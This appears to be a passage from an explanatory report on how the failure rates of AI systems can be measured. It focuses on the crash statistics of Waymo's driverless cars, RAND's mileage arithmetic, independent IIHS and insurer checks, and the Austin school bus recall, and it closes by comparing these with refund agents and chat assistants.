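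OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian investigation was still open in late September. The strength of OpenAI's assurance depends on how completely the logs on both sides recorded what the agent did. OpenAI could do the review in August only because it could still examine activity from June. An organization that deletes its logs after 30 days can't recheck earlier months when it learns of a new kind of failure, so any failures it missed in those months will stay uncounted.

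## Driverless vehicles: what a long, well-measured record shows

A car crash is easier to notice than a wrong refund. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report crashes, including very minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. Outsiders can use the crash reports and the mileage to calculate a failure rate, which they can rarely do for other AI systems.

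### Why RAND asked for 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If the cars kill nobody, the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles

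for 95 per cent confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Strong prior confidence could reduce it to 69 million miles, but a company with only its road record needs all 275 million.

If a death occurs during the test, the test must run longer, and proving an improvement takes far longer. The second and third rows below use the exact method for records with a few failures, and the other rows give RAND's own figures.

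| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no death so far | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 578 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 5% lower | 215 billion |

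For the last two rows, let H be the human death rate and λ the car's. The test should have only a 5 per cent chance of calling an equally dangerous car safer, and an 80 per cent chance of recognising one that really is safer. The distance is then

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]².

Large improvements in safety are much easier to prove than small ones, because the required distance grows rapidly as the driverless death rate (λ) approaches the human rate (H). Cars that killed 80 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers would have about an 87 per cent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths.

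After 43 deaths, RAND's method needs 5 billion miles of driving to support a death rate 20 per cent below the human one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that conservative Bayesian inference needs 79 billion miles in the same case.

The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has since stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a driverless car would need only 224 million miles without a death, because the human rate had risen since 2013.

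Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, whose work with Littlewood set out the limits of such testing. Strigini accepts RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident, but points out that the calculation assumes neither the car nor how it is used changes.

### 271 million miles in five cities

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

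| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, estimated | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

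The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human figure taken as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead much more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

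Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises its results as 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. These reductions have hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so early luck is unlikely to explain them.

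### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

The comparison must also use the same unit for Waymo and human drivers. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts crashes per car, so the human benchmark must count crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

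A second adjustment, for unreported crashes, has a larger effect. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes, while Waymo must report all of its own, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. That is outside the interval in the table, so uncertainty about the benchmark is larger than the sampling error. Waymo said in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This figure is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes estimated at the human rate and the actual 183, and without the correction it would be about 513. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national average, and reporting varies between cities.

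The human benchmark also explains most of the variation in the reduction between cities. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. So Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, although its cars perform similarly in both.

Some critics think the average human driver is too easy a comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in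 general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the comparison, so the results aren't fully independent.

Another objection is that the roads are easy. Analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Matching the benchmark to those roads makes the comparison fair there, but it doesn't support any claim about other roads. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The cars can also request advice from a remote employee, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and their support staff together.

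### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers read reports of 736 crashes from all the companies with driverless technology and judged that people would normally have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is therefore 68 per cent lower, and the 64 crashes imply a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 76 per cent for that reduction.

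Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate, compared with that of human drivers, was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it comes from 555,000 miles, in which an average human driver would have about two crashes. Among the three biggest cities, Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, so the 35 per cent figure there is surprisingly small. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistent standards for what gets reported to the police. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, the human crash rate there looks lower than it is. The IIHS study, which also counted minor crashes, and Waymo's early paper both found a smaller reduction in minor crashes than in crashes with injuries.

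IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on mileage from Waymo and crash reports that the companies had written. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes where the official form recorded an airbag deployment, the company's written description didn't mention it. Anyone who judges crashes from the descriptions alone will therefore miss some of the serious ones.

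Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars are hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while human-driven cars are equally often in front and behind. A language model sorted the crashes, and its labels matched the official fields for crash type in only 74 per cent of cases. Its errors don't explain the small share of single-vehicle crashes, though, since it overcounted these. The pattern fits the reductions that Waymo and IIHS found, but the mix of crash types can't show how often driverless cars crash.

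Jang also measured how much empty cars affect the comparison. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, and about half the driverless crashes involved empty cars. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag are also down by 82 per cent. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain a fall of that size in airbag deployments.

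Together, the insurance claims, the federal crash reports and the separate IIHS analysis are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. The exact reduction is less certain, and the evidence is of little use for judging other companies' cars.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly the distance that RAND asked for. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't list deaths separately. Its record contains three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes depends on how many of those three were fatal:

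| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on the death rate would only just match RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths statistically.

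A car with 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes probably also kills fewer people. This assumes that deaths and serious injuries have the same causes, as they mostly do with human drivers. But a driverless car might have a fault that seldom hurts anyone and is usually fatal when it does.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulation included only crashes that people had caused, so it can't show deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

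### Why fewer take-overs don't prove safety

Before a company removes the driver, it usually tests its cars with a trained person at the wheel. Each time that person or the car ends automated driving, the company records a take-over, or disengagement. Take-overs are far more common than serious accidents, so a decline in their number is visible within months. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's take-over data and found that the models could forecast take-overs well. They still think nobody should use the trend to decide whether a car is safe.

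A take-over depends on the person as well as the car. Nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss dangers that pass without harm. As the software improves, drivers have less to do and may trust it too much. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 10,000 miles and its driver succeeds 99 times in 100. That leaves one missed rescue per million miles. A better version needs rescuing once every 50,000 miles, but the driver now succeeds only 90 times in 100. Take-overs have fallen by more than four-fifths, while missed rescues have doubled to two per million miles. A company can also improve its take-over figure by telling its drivers to intervene less.

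Like other forecasts from reliability growth models, this one can't show whether the latest update made the car worse. That matters because the decision to remove the driver concerns only the latest version. Zhao and colleagues would accept a carefully checked forecast as one source of prior belief, if the company first removed unnecessary take-overs from the data and added the dangers that drivers had missed.

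### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children cross. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 cases by late November and said that at least five came after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. In December, Waymo issued a recall, which for a robotaxi fleet can mean installing new software without bringing the cars to a garage. It had issued another recall in May 2025 because cars running older software could drive into gates and chains.

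A fleet can have a low crash rate while a fault like this continues. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50. Over 20 million miles, the fleet would meet 2,000 buses and pass 40 of them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.04, too few to detect among the dozen or so injury crashes in that distance. But the probability of failure per demand for stopped buses is 2 per cent, which parents would rightly consider unacceptable.

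Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a separate estimate for each situation instead of a single rate. If engineers distinguish rain from dry weather, strong wind from light, and day from night, they get eight situations, each with its own record. The researchers tried this on software that detects people and vehicles in camera images. The separate estimates showed weaknesses and gaps in the data that one overall rate had hidden.

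However, each situation has far less exposure. To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 for stopped buses, a fleet needs 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 30 million miles at the invented rate above. This approach also covers only the situations someone has listed. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), a report on the favourable IIHS study, links to another article about Waymo suspending service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle flooding.

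### Each repair changes the car

Each such recall also changes the system whose miles Waymo counts. Under Littlewood's strict rule, the record would start again with each new version. Waymo instead pools all versions, as researchers commonly do for safety features such as automatic braking, and argues that dividing the miles by version would weaken the comparison statistically.

This is a good reason to pool deaths but not injuries. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025, and it drove more than 90 million more there in the next six months, or about 15 million a month. At its average rate, it would have about 10 injury crashes a month, while human drivers would have 57 over the same distance. Ten crashes would give an estimated reduction of between about 68 and 92 per cent. Waymo could therefore publish a useful injury figure for each version, even if it changed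 the software every month. But 90 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is three times the human rate.

The places and vehicles are changing too. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to run without drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun supervised tests of a new Hyundai model. It also plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore. As with a new version, the old record helps only if the company can show that the new conditions are no more dangerous. That will be harder in Denver, where it snows, than in San Diego. A larger fleet also reaches the end of any confidence horizon sooner.

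### What chat assistants and software agents lack

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash reports. IIHS had reports from several companies but could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage. Similarly, the supplier of a refund agent knows how many requests the agent has handled, but outsiders usually don't. A total would also be less informative than a mileage figure unless the supplier broke it down by type of request, because one request may concern an unopened book and another a month-long dispute over damaged furniture.

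Crashes are also easy to recognise because they leave dents, injuries and insurance claims, and Waymo's sensors record the impact. But a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone doesn't appear in a crash record. The Austin cases came to light because the buses had cameras. A shop has no equivalent way to spot a refund agent paying $80 instead of $60, so it has to check a sample of cases itself.

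Federal rules require the companies to report collisions, even very minor ones. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. The supplier of a refund agent has no comparable duty to report every wrong payment, so it can choose which failures to count.

Finally, police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades, but few shops know how often their own employees get refunds wrong. A shop could find out fairly cheaply by mixing employees' past decisions with the agent's and asking someone to judge them all without knowing who made which. The developer of a chat assistant that gives advice on illness, divorce and homework would first have to decide which human adviser to compare it with, and what counts as a failure in each conversation.
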